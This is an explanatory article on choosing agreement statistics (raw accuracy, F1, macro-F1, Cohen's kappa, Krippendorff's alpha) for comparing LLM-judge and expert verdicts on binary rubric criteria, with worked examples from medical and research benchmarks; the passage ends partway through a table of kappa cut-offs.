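# Choosing agreement statistics for binary rubric-criterion judgments

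## Judge and expert verdicts on a rubric criterion

To evaluate language models, researchers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria stating what a good answer to one question contains or avoids. An answer either meets each criterion or does not. Rubrics are used for questions with no single correct answer, such as a request for medical advice or a business report. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for somewhere to have dinner on a Tuesday with a vegan friend in New York. Many restaurants would do, but a suitable one has to be open on Tuesday night, offer vegan dishes and be in the city.

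Experts are too slow and expensive to check every answer, so a second language model, the judge, usually does the checking. To test the judge, researchers have experts check a sample of the same answers, then use an agreement statistic to summarize how closely the verdicts match. Common choices include raw accuracy, F1, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, balanced accuracy and correlation coefficients. These statistics measure different things and can rank the same judges in opposite orders, especially when the answers meet most of the criteria.

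### From a criterion to a verdict

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much base his blood lacks) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). Doctors do not give all of that at once, because rapid correction is itself dangerous, and the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq.

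Suppose a response quotes the patient's values correctly, shows the arithmetic, gets 780 mEq, and advises giving the whole amount within four hours. It does not mention any danger in this or say how severe the acidosis is. The table lists the seven criteria in shortened form, with their weights and the verdicts this response deserves.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | met |
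| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid complications | 4 | not met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq before noting the adjusted, safer dose | 3 | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | not met |
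| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | met |

Judges can make mistakes on criteria like the one in the fourth row. The response shows the steps but never adjusts the dose, so it satisfies half of the criterion. A widely used judge prompt from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, has a rule for such cases. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt. The judge receives the conversation, the response and one criterion, then writes a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". The response must satisfy every part of the criterion, but it need not cover every example listed after "such as" or "including".

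A verdict records whether one response met one criterion, as "true" (met) or "false" (not met), with no partial credit. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts HealthBench cases to Japan, and one of its criteria gives nine points for telling a user with chest pain to call 119, the Japanese emergency number. Of 54 responses from 18 models, 48 met this criterion. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number, so they received none of the nine points.

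Researchers vary the procedure around the verdict. The judges in *ProfBench* see the response and the criterion without the original question, and those that do not reason at length answer only yes or no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, also makes a separate call to the judge for each criterion, to keep the judge's impression of one quality from affecting its verdict on another. It also allows a third answer, "cannot assess", for responses that provide too little information. Zhang and colleagues tried ratings from 0 to 10 in place of true and false. The binary verdict remains the usual choice, and it is the one that allows a simple comparison with an expert's verdict.

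The last row of the table has a negative weight, so "met" there means that the fault is present. The HealthBench prompt contains worked examples showing that a good response should get "false" on a criterion that describes something bad. A reader therefore has to check the sign of the weight to know whether "met" helped the response.

### From verdicts to a score

A rubric score adds up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divides by the most points it could have earned. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the weights of the n criteria, and let z be 1 where the verdict is "met" and 0 where it is "not met". Then

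rubric score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The bicarbonate response, whose advice could harm the patient, earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points. The positive weights sum to 22, so its score is 7/22, or about 0.32. A judge that overlooked the second half of the fourth criterion would award three more points, for a score of 0.45. A judge that wrongly credited the safe dose would raise the score to 0.55.

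Zhang and colleagues use this formula, and Hisada and colleagues follow HealthBench in scoring each case the same way. A response that triggers enough penalties can score below zero, and Rao and Callison-Burch limit scores to between 0 and 1. In their training experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with four fixed ones, from 0.3 for optional criteria to 1.0 for essential ones, and reworded faults as things to avoid so that "met" always earned credit. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and return a single overall rating, which leaves no separate verdicts to compare with an expert's.

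The formula assumes the rubric is correct. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducted eight points for telling the user what to do while waiting for an ambulance, even though this is good advice. A judge and a physician could agree that a response met this criterion, and the score would still move in the wrong direction. Agreement on verdicts is evidence about the judge, but it can't show whether the criteria deserve their weights.

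### Two uses for the score

The older use of rubric scores is evaluation. Researchers average each model's scores over many questions and use the averages only to compare models, as Hisada and colleagues did for 18 models on 79 consultations.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and is updated so that responses with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code against tests. Medical advice can't be checked this way, so Gunjal and colleagues used the rubric score as the reward, with one language model as the policy and another as the judge.

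Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, which form a response group. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt, Zhang and colleagues eight. Every response gets a reward, and the algorithm then computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

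Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods estimated the expected reward with a second trained model, often about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with the others generated from the same prompt.

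Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the advantages are about +0.47 for each response with 0.8, −0.28 for the one with 0.6 and −2.56 for the one with 0. Training discourages the response with 0.6 because its reward is below the group mean. If all eight had received 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. A wrong verdict therefore affects training through the differences between responses in a group, whereas in evaluation it shifts an average.

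### The two-by-two table

To check a judge, researchers need expert labels, which are an expert's own verdicts on the same responses and criteria. These labels are laborious to produce. For *ProfBench*, Wang and colleagues recruited 38 annotators, many with a doctorate or an MBA, who wrote the questions and criteria and then marked three model responses on every criterion. Each task took an annotator 10 to 20 hours, and 80 tasks yielded 7,347 response-criterion pairs. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians mark each response and settled their disagreements in a review. Zhang and colleagues instead used the majority vote of three stronger language models as their standard, so their figures measure agreement with other models rather than with people.

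The judge and the expert each mark the criterion as met or not met, which gives four possible outcomes. "Met" is the positive class, as in the medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026).

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: met** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Expert: not met** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

"True" and "false" here assume the expert is right. "Positive" does not imply approval. A false positive gives the response points it did not earn if the criterion has positive weight, but takes points away if the criterion describes a fault. Fields also differ in which class they call positive. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety example in which the positive class is a violation and only 8.3% of the cases are positive. In rubric data, positives are often the majority.

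Four rates follow from the table.

- The met rate is the share of expert labels that are "met", or (TP + FN) ÷ (TP + FN + FP + TN). Statisticians call it prevalence.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is TP ÷ (TP + FN): of the criteria the expert marks met, the share the judge also marks met. Its other names are sensitivity and recall.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is TN ÷ (TN + FP): of the criteria the expert marks not met, the share the judge also marks not met. Its other name is specificity.
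- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP ÷ (FP + TN), or one minus the TNR. It is the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits as met.

The met rate depends on the criteria and the responses, not on the judge. It is high when strong models answer an easy rubric. It is 48.2% in the data of Hisada and colleagues, and 77% in a set of 6,853 labelled verdicts that Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, used to choose a judge for a midwifery assistant in Zanzibar. The TPR and the TNR each describe the judge on one row of the table. Both are needed because a judge can make either one perfect by giving the same answer every time.

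### Three judges

In this example, an expert gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 900 (90%) are "met" and 100 are "not met". Three hypothetical judges assess the same 1,000 cases.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | TNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 855 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B (strict) | 765 | 135 | 10 | 90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C (always "met") | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

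Judge A rarely rejects a criterion that the expert accepts, but it accepts 40 of the 100 that the expert rejects. Judge B accepts only 10 of those 100, but it rejects 135 criteria that the expert accepts, three times as many as A. Judge C can reach its verdicts without reading the responses. The table includes it as a floor because any statistic that gives C a high score is measuring something other than judgment.

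Real judges vary in much the same way. Ren compared five language models' verdicts with physicians' labels, using a constant answer of "met" as a baseline.

| Judge in Ren's comparison | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 80.7% | 69.5% |
| gpt-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% |

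Each judge in the table has a lower TPR and a higher TNR than the one above it. No judge beats another on both, so the rates alone are not enough to identify the best judge. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because it gave "met" verdicts about as often as the physicians did and partly because it is an open model that others can rerun.

Newer judges may have the same problem. Hisada and colleagues tested nine configurations of 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, and all nine gave lower case scores on average than the physicians' labels implied. The gap ranged from about 0.05 to 0.22, where 1 is all the available points. These judges seem to be strict in the way judge B is, though a case score can also be low because the judge reports faults that are not there.

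The hypothetical judges A and B show the same trade-off with rounder numbers. B catches 30 unmet criteria that A misses, and A credits 90 met criteria that B rejects. Which judge is better, and does the answer change when the verdicts are used as the reward for training a policy instead of in a benchmark?

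## Raw accuracy and F1

Raw accuracy is the share of verdicts on which judge and expert agree, or (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + FN + FP + TN). Judge A agrees with the expert on 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 verdicts, so its accuracy is 0.915. Judge B scores 0.855 and judge C 0.900. C scores higher than B even though C answers "met" every time without reading a response, while B catches 90 of the 100 unmet criteria.

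The met rate explains this. If m stands for the met rate, then

accuracy = m × TPR + (1 − m) × TNR

and at m = 0.9 the TPR has nine times the weight of the TNR. B's TPR is 0.10 below A's, which costs it 0.09 in accuracy. Its TNR is 0.30 higher, which wins back only 0.03. On responses that met fewer criteria, the same two judges could swap places. They would tie at a met rate of 75%, and at 50% B would score 0.875 against A's 0.775.

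An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the met rate, because a judge that always answers "met" has an accuracy equal to that rate. An accuracy of 0.90 is poor if 90% of the labels are "met" and good if half of them are.

### Precision, recall and F1

F1 comes from document search, where irrelevant documents are so numerous that leaving most of them out is no achievement. It combines recall, which is another name for the TPR, with precision, the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the expert confirms:

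precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does, so a judge needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Judge A has a precision of 0.955 and a recall of 0.950, for an F1 of 0.953. Judge B has a precision of 0.987 and a recall of 0.850, for an F1 of 0.913. Judge C has a precision of 0.900 and a recall of 1.000, for an F1 of 0.947, so it again scores higher than B.

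The score of an always-met judge follows from the formula. As shares of all verdicts, its true positives are m, its false positives are 1 − m, and it has no false negatives. Its F1 is therefore

2m ÷ (2m + 1 − m) = 2m ÷ (1 + m)

which is 0.67 at a met rate of 50%, 0.87 at 77% and 0.947 at 90%.

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the expert's sample had contained another thousand unmet criteria, and the judge had correctly marked every one as unmet, its F1 would be the same. Ignoring true negatives made sense for document search, but a rubric judge has to recognise unmet criteria as well as met ones.

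Swapping the positive class changes the result substantially. With "not met" as the positive class, F1 becomes 2TN ÷ (2TN + FP + FN), and the scores are 0.585 for A, 0.554 for B and 0 for C. The constant judge, C, scores 0 because it never answers "not met". B identifies 90 unmet criteria to A's 60, but still trails A because it also rejects 135 criteria that the expert accepts. B's precision on "not met" verdicts is 0.40 (90 of 225), compared with 0.57 for A (60 of 105).

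Judge A's F1 is either 0.953 or 0.585, depending on which class counts as positive, so a paper that reports "F1" without naming the class could be reporting either. Statisticians who study agreement between raters call the two scores positive and negative agreement. F1 is the same whichever rater counts as the reference, because exchanging judge and expert only swaps false positives with false negatives. Researchers can therefore also use it to compare two physicians.

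### Averaging the two scores

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met".

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.915 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.947 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.769 | 0.734 | 0.474 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.916 | 0.877 | 0.853 |

Macro-F1 ranks judge C last by a wide margin, and no other judge that ignores the responses can do much better. Suppose a judge marks a random share q of the criteria "met". Its precision for "met" will be about the met rate m and its recall about q, so its F1 for "met" will be about the harmonic mean of m and q. Similarly, its F1 for "not met" will be about the harmonic mean of 1 − m and 1 − q. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the two scores add up to at most about (m + q)/2 + (2 − m − q)/2 = 1, and their mean, the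 macro-F1, is at most about 0.5. This gives macro-F1 a usable baseline at any met rate, which raw accuracy and the F1 for "met" both lack.

Weighted F1 averages the same two scores in proportion to how common each class is. At a 90% met rate it is nearly the F1 for "met" again, and judge C scores 0.853. Micro-F1 adds up the counts for both classes before applying the formula. Every disagreement is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, and the formula reduces to

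2(TP + TN) ÷ (2(TP + TN) + 2(FP + FN))

which is raw accuracy under another name.

Macro-F1 still depends on the met rate, because precision does. The next table keeps the TPR and TNR of judges A and B fixed and changes only the met rate.

| Met rate | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Macro-F1, A | Macro-F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.915 | 0.855 | 0.769 | 0.734 |
| 77% | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
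| 50% | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.768 | 0.875 |

B has a higher macro-F1 than A once the met rate falls below about 84%, although A still has higher accuracy at 77%. B's macro-F1 ranges from 0.734 to 0.875 across the rows, even though its error rates on met and unmet criteria stay the same.

Rare positives have a similar effect in the safety example from Collot and colleagues. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms and scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1.

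Ren's midwifery judges show how much this matters. Their TPRs and TNRs, combined with the 77% met rate in the physicians' labels, give the following approximate scores.

| Judge in Ren's comparison | Accuracy | F1 for "met" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
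| gpt-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| gpt-5 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The strictest judge, gpt-5, catches the most unmet criteria, yet it scores lower on accuracy and on F1 for "met" than a baseline that always answers "met". Macro-F1 corrects this by ranking gpt-5 above the baseline, but still ranks it below every other judge.

### What "macro" averages over

Researchers also use "macro" for averages over things other than the two classes. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) state that their macro average is over "the two verdict classes, not … the 34 criteria" in their data. An average over criteria would compute an F1 for each criterion and give rare and common criteria the same weight. "Micro" would then mean pooling the counts from all the criteria.

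*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) macro-averages results across research papers. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computes macro-F1 within each of 12 reports and then averages the 12 values.

When F1 is calculated on small units and then averaged, it can be undefined for a unit where one class is absent. If a response meets every criterion and the judge agrees, the F1 for "not met" is 0 ÷ 0. Counting that as zero would give the judge a macro-F1 of 0.5 on that response despite perfect agreement. Han and Kim treat such values as missing.

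Hisada and colleagues call macro-F1 "balanced F1", which is easy to confuse with balanced accuracy, a different statistic. On 911 criteria in their Japanese data, two physicians agreed 75.6% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 0.756. The two figures match because macro-F1 is close to raw accuracy when both classes are about equally common, so the choice between them matters only when the classes are unequal.

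### Why rubric benchmarks chose macro-F1

Much current practice follows HealthBench, whose physician labels are public. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 34 criteria, and that 77.0% of the verdicts were "met". On labels like these, a judge that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and a macro-F1 of 0.44.

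Several later benchmarks adopted HealthBench's macro-F1, citing class imbalance. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, argues that macro-F1 is less sensitive to imbalance than raw agreement is, because each class contributes half the score. *LiveMedBench* makes the same argument, but its printed formula for the F1 of "met" omits false positives, apparently by mistake. Under that formula, a judge that always answers "met" would get a perfect score on that class.

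Unmet criteria can also outnumber met ones, as in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which uses macro-F1 as its main measure for that reason. Macro-F1 suits both kinds of imbalance because swapping the two classes does not change it.

The same benchmark sets a standard for an acceptable judge. Three senior physicians marked each response, and the researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement. The judge passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their mean. A small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval.

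Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also cited unequal classes when choosing a metric in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, but they chose balanced accuracy instead of F1.

### The scores that benchmarks report

Judges have done only moderately well against HealthBench's physicians. Han and Kim took 1,000 of the physician-labelled cases, excluded ties and used the physicians' majority verdict as the standard. Five models from three companies voted on each of the 799 cases in the evaluation sample. The panel's macro-F1 ranged from 0.619 to 0.689, depending on how the instructions were worded. HealthBench's official judge prompt produced the lowest score, 0.062 below the version that used the benchmark's annotation guideline. Since the cases and labels were the same, a change in met rate can't explain the gap.

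Hisada and colleagues ran a smaller check on 52 HealthBench cases that overlapped with their own. Their judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The judges were close to the physicians by that standard, but 0.67 is not far above the 0.5 that guessing can achieve.

*LiveMedBench* reports a wider gap. Two physicians assessed 292 criteria from 50 cases, and the judge, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.76 against them, compared with 0.89 between the physicians. A judge could in principle score above 0.89, although the paper treats that figure as a theoretical upper bound. In Hisada and colleagues' data, two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but the final labels, settled after review, scored 0.858 against one and 0.898 against the other. A judge whose verdicts resembled such final labels could also agree with each physician more than the physicians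 agreed with each other.

*PaperBench* has a harder judging task. AI agents try to reproduce machine learning papers from scratch, and the judge reads their code and results to decide whether each of hundreds of criteria is met. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. These are the F1 scores and per-paper judging costs for OpenAI models from early 2025.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
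|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

*PaperBench* chose o3-mini, which cost less than a tenth as much as o1 and scored almost the same. It scored 0.83 overall, but its scores varied widely by type of criterion, with 0.94 on whether the results matched the paper's and only 0.72 on whether the code correctly implemented a method. The 0.72 is the relevant score for anyone who wants to use o3-mini on code alone, as a cheaper version of *PaperBench* does.

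*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three judges on 303 long reports written by AI research agents, using labels from nine experts. The judges' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.760. The paper notes that these exceed the 0.709 reported for HealthBench, but this is weak evidence that its judges are better or its criteria clearer. Judge B's macro-F1 moved by 0.14 when only the met rate changed, nearly three times the largest gap between these scores and HealthBench's. Macro-F1 can be used to compare judges on the same labels, but comparing results across benchmarks also requires the met rate or, better still, the TPR and TNR.

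### Two verdicts or three

*ResearchRubrics* and *DRBench Pro* both tried a third verdict, "partially satisfied", and found higher agreement with only two verdicts. Huang and colleagues collected 3,695 human judgments on whether reports covered particular facts, with two annotators for each and a third to settle disagreements. They scored three judges on the original three-way verdicts, and again after merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied".

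| Judge in *DRBench Pro* | Macro-F1, two verdicts | Macro-F1, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

*ResearchRubrics* reports three-way scores of 0.527 to 0.567, roughly 0.2 lower than its two-way scores. It concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

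Merging two labels removes every disagreement between them and creates no new ones, so raw agreement cannot fall, and macro-F1 usually rises. In both studies, the researchers merged the labels after the judges had given their verdicts. The higher scores come from a coarser comparison of the same verdicts and do not show that judges read more accurately when asked a yes-or-no question.

The other reason is that the score for guessing depends on the number of labels. With k equally common labels, a judge that picks one at random has a precision and recall of 1/k on each label, so its macro-F1 is also 1/k. That is 0.5 for two labels and 0.33 for three, a drop of 0.17. The drops in *ResearchRubrics* were between 0.16 and 0.22, so the statistic itself could account for much of the apparent loss.

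On *DRBench Pro*, DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly trails Qwen 3.8 Max with three verdicts but overtakes it when "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" are merged. Merging helped DeepSeek far more, which suggests that many of its errors were confusions between those two labels. Anyone choosing between these judges should compare them on the scale used for the final rubric score. For *DRBench Pro* that is the two-way scale, because only fully satisfied criteria earn credit.

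### Criticism of F1

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) raise several objections to F1, including its sensitivity to the number of labels. They had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 supportive conversations on scales from four frameworks. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 (out of 100) on a framework with three-point scales and 32.0 on one with seven-point scales, but their weighted kappa was lower on the first (0.46) than on the second (0.60). Weighted kappa corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, whereas F1 treated a rating of 5 instead of 6 as a complete error.

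They also found that F1 depends heavily on where researchers split a scale in two. For one item, on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 between crowdworkers and experts ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the split. Verdicts that are binary from the start avoid this problem, but merging three labels into two reintroduces it, since researchers could equally well count "partially satisfied" as met or unmet.

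Their remaining objection, that F1 can be high even when agreement on the rarer class is poor, applies to binary verdicts. Macro-F1 partly addresses this, and judge C's score falls from 0.947 to 0.474 under it. But judge A's respectable macro-F1 of 0.769 is the average of 0.953 on met criteria and 0.585 on unmet ones, and a paper that reports only the average omits the weaker score. Kumar and colleagues recommend chance-corrected agreement instead, with the agreement among experts as the benchmark for the model.

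## Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters who never read the responses would still agree on some verdicts. If each says "met" at random 90% of the time, they will both say "met" on 81% of the verdicts and both say "not met" on another 1%, for an agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, but they calculate the chance level differently.

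### Kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. Its chance level is the agreement expected if the two raters' verdicts were independent but each rater's met rate stayed the same. In the running example, 90% of the expert's 1,000 verdicts are "met", as are 89.5% of judge A's (855 true positives and 40 false positives). By chance, both would say "met" on 0.900 × 0.895 = 0.8055 of the verdicts and "not met" on 0.100 × 0.105 = 0.0105. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the sum, 0.816.

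The observed agreement, pₒ, is the raw accuracy of 0.915. Judge A therefore exceeds chance by 0.915 − 0.816 = 0.099, while a perfect judge would exceed it by 1 − 0.816 = 0.184. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = 0.099 ÷ 0.184 = 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it. Judge B marks criteria "met" less often, so its expected agreement (pₑ) is 0.72 and its kappa is 0.135 ÷ 0.28 = 0.48. Judge C always marks criteria "met", so its expected and observed agreement are both 0.90 and its kappa is 0.

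A judge that always gives the same verdict has a kappa of 0 against any expert whose verdicts vary, and a judge that guesses at random scores about 0. But kappa still depends on the met rate for judges that read the responses.

### Alpha and Scott's pi

Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

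alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Judge A and the expert differ on 45 + 40 = 85 of 1,000 verdicts, so Dₒ is 0.085.

For the expected disagreement, Dₑ, put both raters' verdicts into one pool, draw two at random without putting the first one back, and ask how often they differ. If the pool holds n verdicts, of which n₁ are "met" and n₀ are "not met", then

Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ ÷ (n(n − 1))

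Judge A and the expert have 2,000 pooled verdicts, 1,795 "met" and 205 "not met". Dₑ is 0.184, and alpha is 1 − 0.085 ÷ 0.184 = 0.54.

Scott's pi, an older coefficient from 1955, uses the same pool but in effect puts the first verdict back before drawing the second. Its expected disagreement is 2n₁n₀ ÷ n², slightly smaller than alpha's, and the two coefficients are related by

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) ÷ n

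Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that alpha corrects a small-sample bias in pi's estimate of chance agreement. With 2,000 verdicts the correction is about 0.0002 for judge A, but it matters in very small samples. In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers agree on six of ten items, and pi is 0.048 while alpha is 0.095.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
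|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.915 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Expected agreement, kappa | 0.816 | 0.720 | 0.900 |
| Expected agreement, pi | 0.816 | 0.728 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.538 | 0.482 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 0.538 | 0.467 | −0.053 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.538 | 0.468 | −0.052 |

### The effect of pooling

Judge A marks criteria as met almost exactly as often as the expert does, so all three coefficients are the same for Judge A. For Judges B and C, pi and alpha are lower than kappa because these judges' met rates differ from the expert's.

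Kappa calculates expected agreement from each rater's own met rate. Judge B is stricter than the expert (a met rate of 77.5% against 90%), which lowers the expected agreement and so offsets part of the disagreement that the strictness causes. Pi and alpha use the average of the two rates, 83.75%, for both raters, so they don't adjust for the difference. For two raters and binary verdicts, expected agreement is higher under pi than under kappa by half the squared difference between the met rates. For judge B that is 0.125² ÷ 2, or about 0.008.

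Alpha can be negative for a judge that is merely uninformative, as it is for Judge C. When C's verdicts are pooled with the expert's, 95% are "met". Two raters drawing verdicts at random from that pool would agree 90.5% of the time, but C and the expert agree only 90% of the time, so alpha falls below zero.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a defect in kappa. They object that kappa is lower for raters who agree on how common each category is, and that systematic disagreement can inflate it. The effect is small in the running example. Suppose two raters disagreed as often as B and the expert do, with the same pool of verdicts, but each said "met" 83.75% of the time. Their kappa would be 0.467, below B's 0.482, even though neither was stricter than the other.

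Artstein and Poesio think the objection is overstated, because observed and expected agreement come from the same verdicts and cannot vary independently. They would choose between the coefficients according to purpose. Pi or alpha is appropriate for testing whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with other raters, because every difference between raters counts against the procedure. Kappa is more informative about whether to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. They give the example of an investor with one optimistic and one pessimistic analyst. The two seldom agree, but when both say "buy", the advice is more trustworthy than the same advice from two optimists.

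Comparing a judge with an expert fits neither purpose well. The expert sets the standard, so the two are not interchangeable, as pi and alpha treat them. But a judge that is too strict is making errors, and it is hard to see why a measure of its accuracy should excuse some of them. (Some statisticians would drop the chance correction altogether when one rater's labels count as the truth.)

The choice between kappa and alpha seldom changes the result much. The next table gives approximate values for Ren's midwifery judges, calculated from their TPRs and TNRs and the physicians' met rate of 77%.

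| Judge in Ren's comparison | Judge's met rate | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 100% | 0 | −0.13 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 87% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Nemotron-253B | 82% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| gpt-5-mini | 69% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| gpt-5 | 58% | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Even for gpt-5, whose met rate is 19 percentage points below the physicians', alpha is only about 0.02 lower than kappa. The gap becomes serious when the met rates differ more. A judge that credited 600 of the expert's 900 met criteria and none of the 100 unmet ones would have a kappa of 0.29 and an alpha of 0.20. A small gap can also matter if a paper uses a fixed cut-off that falls between the two values. Reporting both raters' met rates lets readers see the cause of any gap.

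### More raters, missing labels and graded scales

The original form of Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing labels, so it suits rubric data, where different experts often label different responses.

For a criterion with m verdicts, alpha pairs each verdict with the other m − 1 and gives each pair a weight of 1/(m − 1), so that every verdict counts once. A criterion with only one verdict drops out because there is no other verdict to compare it with. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items on a five-point scale but leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One item has a single rating, which is excluded, so 40 ratings remain and alpha is 0.743.

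That value counts every disagreement equally. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, which gives 0.815 for the same ratings if the scale is treated as a ranking and 0.849 if its steps are treated as equal. Weighting can change alpha much more than this. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive they made a political candidate sound. Alpha was 0.48 with all disagreements counted equally and 0.76 with the scale treated as a ranking, because most disagreements were between neighbouring points.

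For binary verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha is the same whichever distance function is used, because all disagreements are the same size. This makes it hard to compare with an alpha for ratings from 1 to 5, where small disagreements can count less than large ones.

Kappa also has versions for more than two raters, but their names are confusing. In 1971 Fleiss published a coefficient for many raters and called it kappa, but it extends Scott's pi because it pools the raters' verdicts. Artstein and Poesio point out that many later papers reporting a kappa for three or more raters use Fleiss's coefficient. With a reasonable number of items, it is nearly identical to alpha.

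### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often attach a verbal label to kappa values, usually one from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977).

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
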